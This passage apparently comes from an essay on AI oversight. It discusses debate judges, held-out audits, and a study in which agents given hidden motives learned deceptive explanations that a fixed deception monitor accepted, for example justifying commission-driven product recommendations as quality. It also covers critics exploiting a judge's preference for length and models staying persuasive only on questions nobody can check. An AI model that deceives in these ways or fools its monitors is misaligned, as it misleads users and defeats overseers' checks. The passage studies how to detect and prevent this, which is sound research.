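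Debate changes the expected reward on the 30 uncheckable questions by changing how often the judge approves true and false answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a critic reduced approval of persuasive falsehoods from 85% to 55% and of true answers from 60% to 58%. True answers would then receive slightly more reward. But a critic that wins by persuading the judge could lower both rates equally, leaving persuasive falsehoods with the same 25-point advantage.

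In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

The judge in this experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and a critic can usually point to a mathematical error. But a forecast about the next AI model may contain no step that a weaker judge can recognise as wrong. To find out whether debate still helps there, a developer would have to track how well the judge's verdicts match audited answers during training. The reward alone would not be enough, because it could rise whether the solver was getting better or learning to fool the judge.

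### Learning honesty or learning the boundary

When training penalises a falsehood that a check has caught, the model can learn to avoid all falsehoods or only those that this check catches, and both lessons fit the penalty equally well. If new checks let the developer verify answers to 20 of the 30 previously uncheckable questions, a model that learns which ten remain uncheckable can still gain by being persuasive on those.

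Better checking makes the conditional policy less rewarding. If the approval rates on those 20 questions become the same as on the original 70, the policy's advantage falls from 0.075 to 0.025, and the model must misjudge fewer than 6% of questions to benefit from it. Combined with the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, this may keep an honest model honest, but it is less likely to change one that already persuades.

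Li and colleagues trained agents in role-plays where the agent had a hidden motive or had made a mistake, and a user asked about it. A second model checked the full record for deception and lowered the agent's reward when it found any. With one fixed monitor, deception declined at first and then rose sharply as the agent found explanations that the monitor accepted. For example, an agent that recommended expensive brands for a secret commission learned to say that their quality was higher.

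The researchers then trained the monitor along with the agent. The monitor had to quote the deceptive passage and the evidence against it, and a third model checked whether the evidence supported the accusation. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers in the role-plays.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.3% | 80.9% | 69.0% |
| Fixed monitor giving a verdict | 86.7% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
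| Fixed monitor citing evidence | 60.4% | 22.4% | 96.6% |
| Monitor trained with the agent | 6.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% |

The figures in the bottom row have a wide spread of 17 to 19 points, but most differ greatly from those for the fixed monitors. A smaller monitor, with 3 billion parameters, did as well against the largest agent as a monitor of that agent's size.

These agents left evidence in the record, such as the instruction about the commission. A persuasive claim about a question nobody can settle leaves no such evidence, so even a monitor that keeps improving would have nothing to quote. Li and colleagues show that updating a check can keep a model from evading it, but we can't tell from their experiment whether the agents became honest about anything outside the record.

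A developer can get some evidence on this by keeping one kind of check out of training. Suppose the company also has contracts in Hungarian. The developer audits Polish answers during training but never lets a Hungarian audit affect the reward, then compares the two languages using clauses the assistant has been shown to understand. If persuasive falsehoods become rare in Polish but stay common in Hungarian, the assistant has learned to avoid them only in the audited language. If they become rare in both, it has learned something broader, though perhaps only that contracts get audited.

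The reserved check loses its value if the developer relies on it too often. A developer who tries ten versions of the training and keeps the one with the best Hungarian results has selected for passing the Hungarian audit, even though no model was rewarded for passing it.
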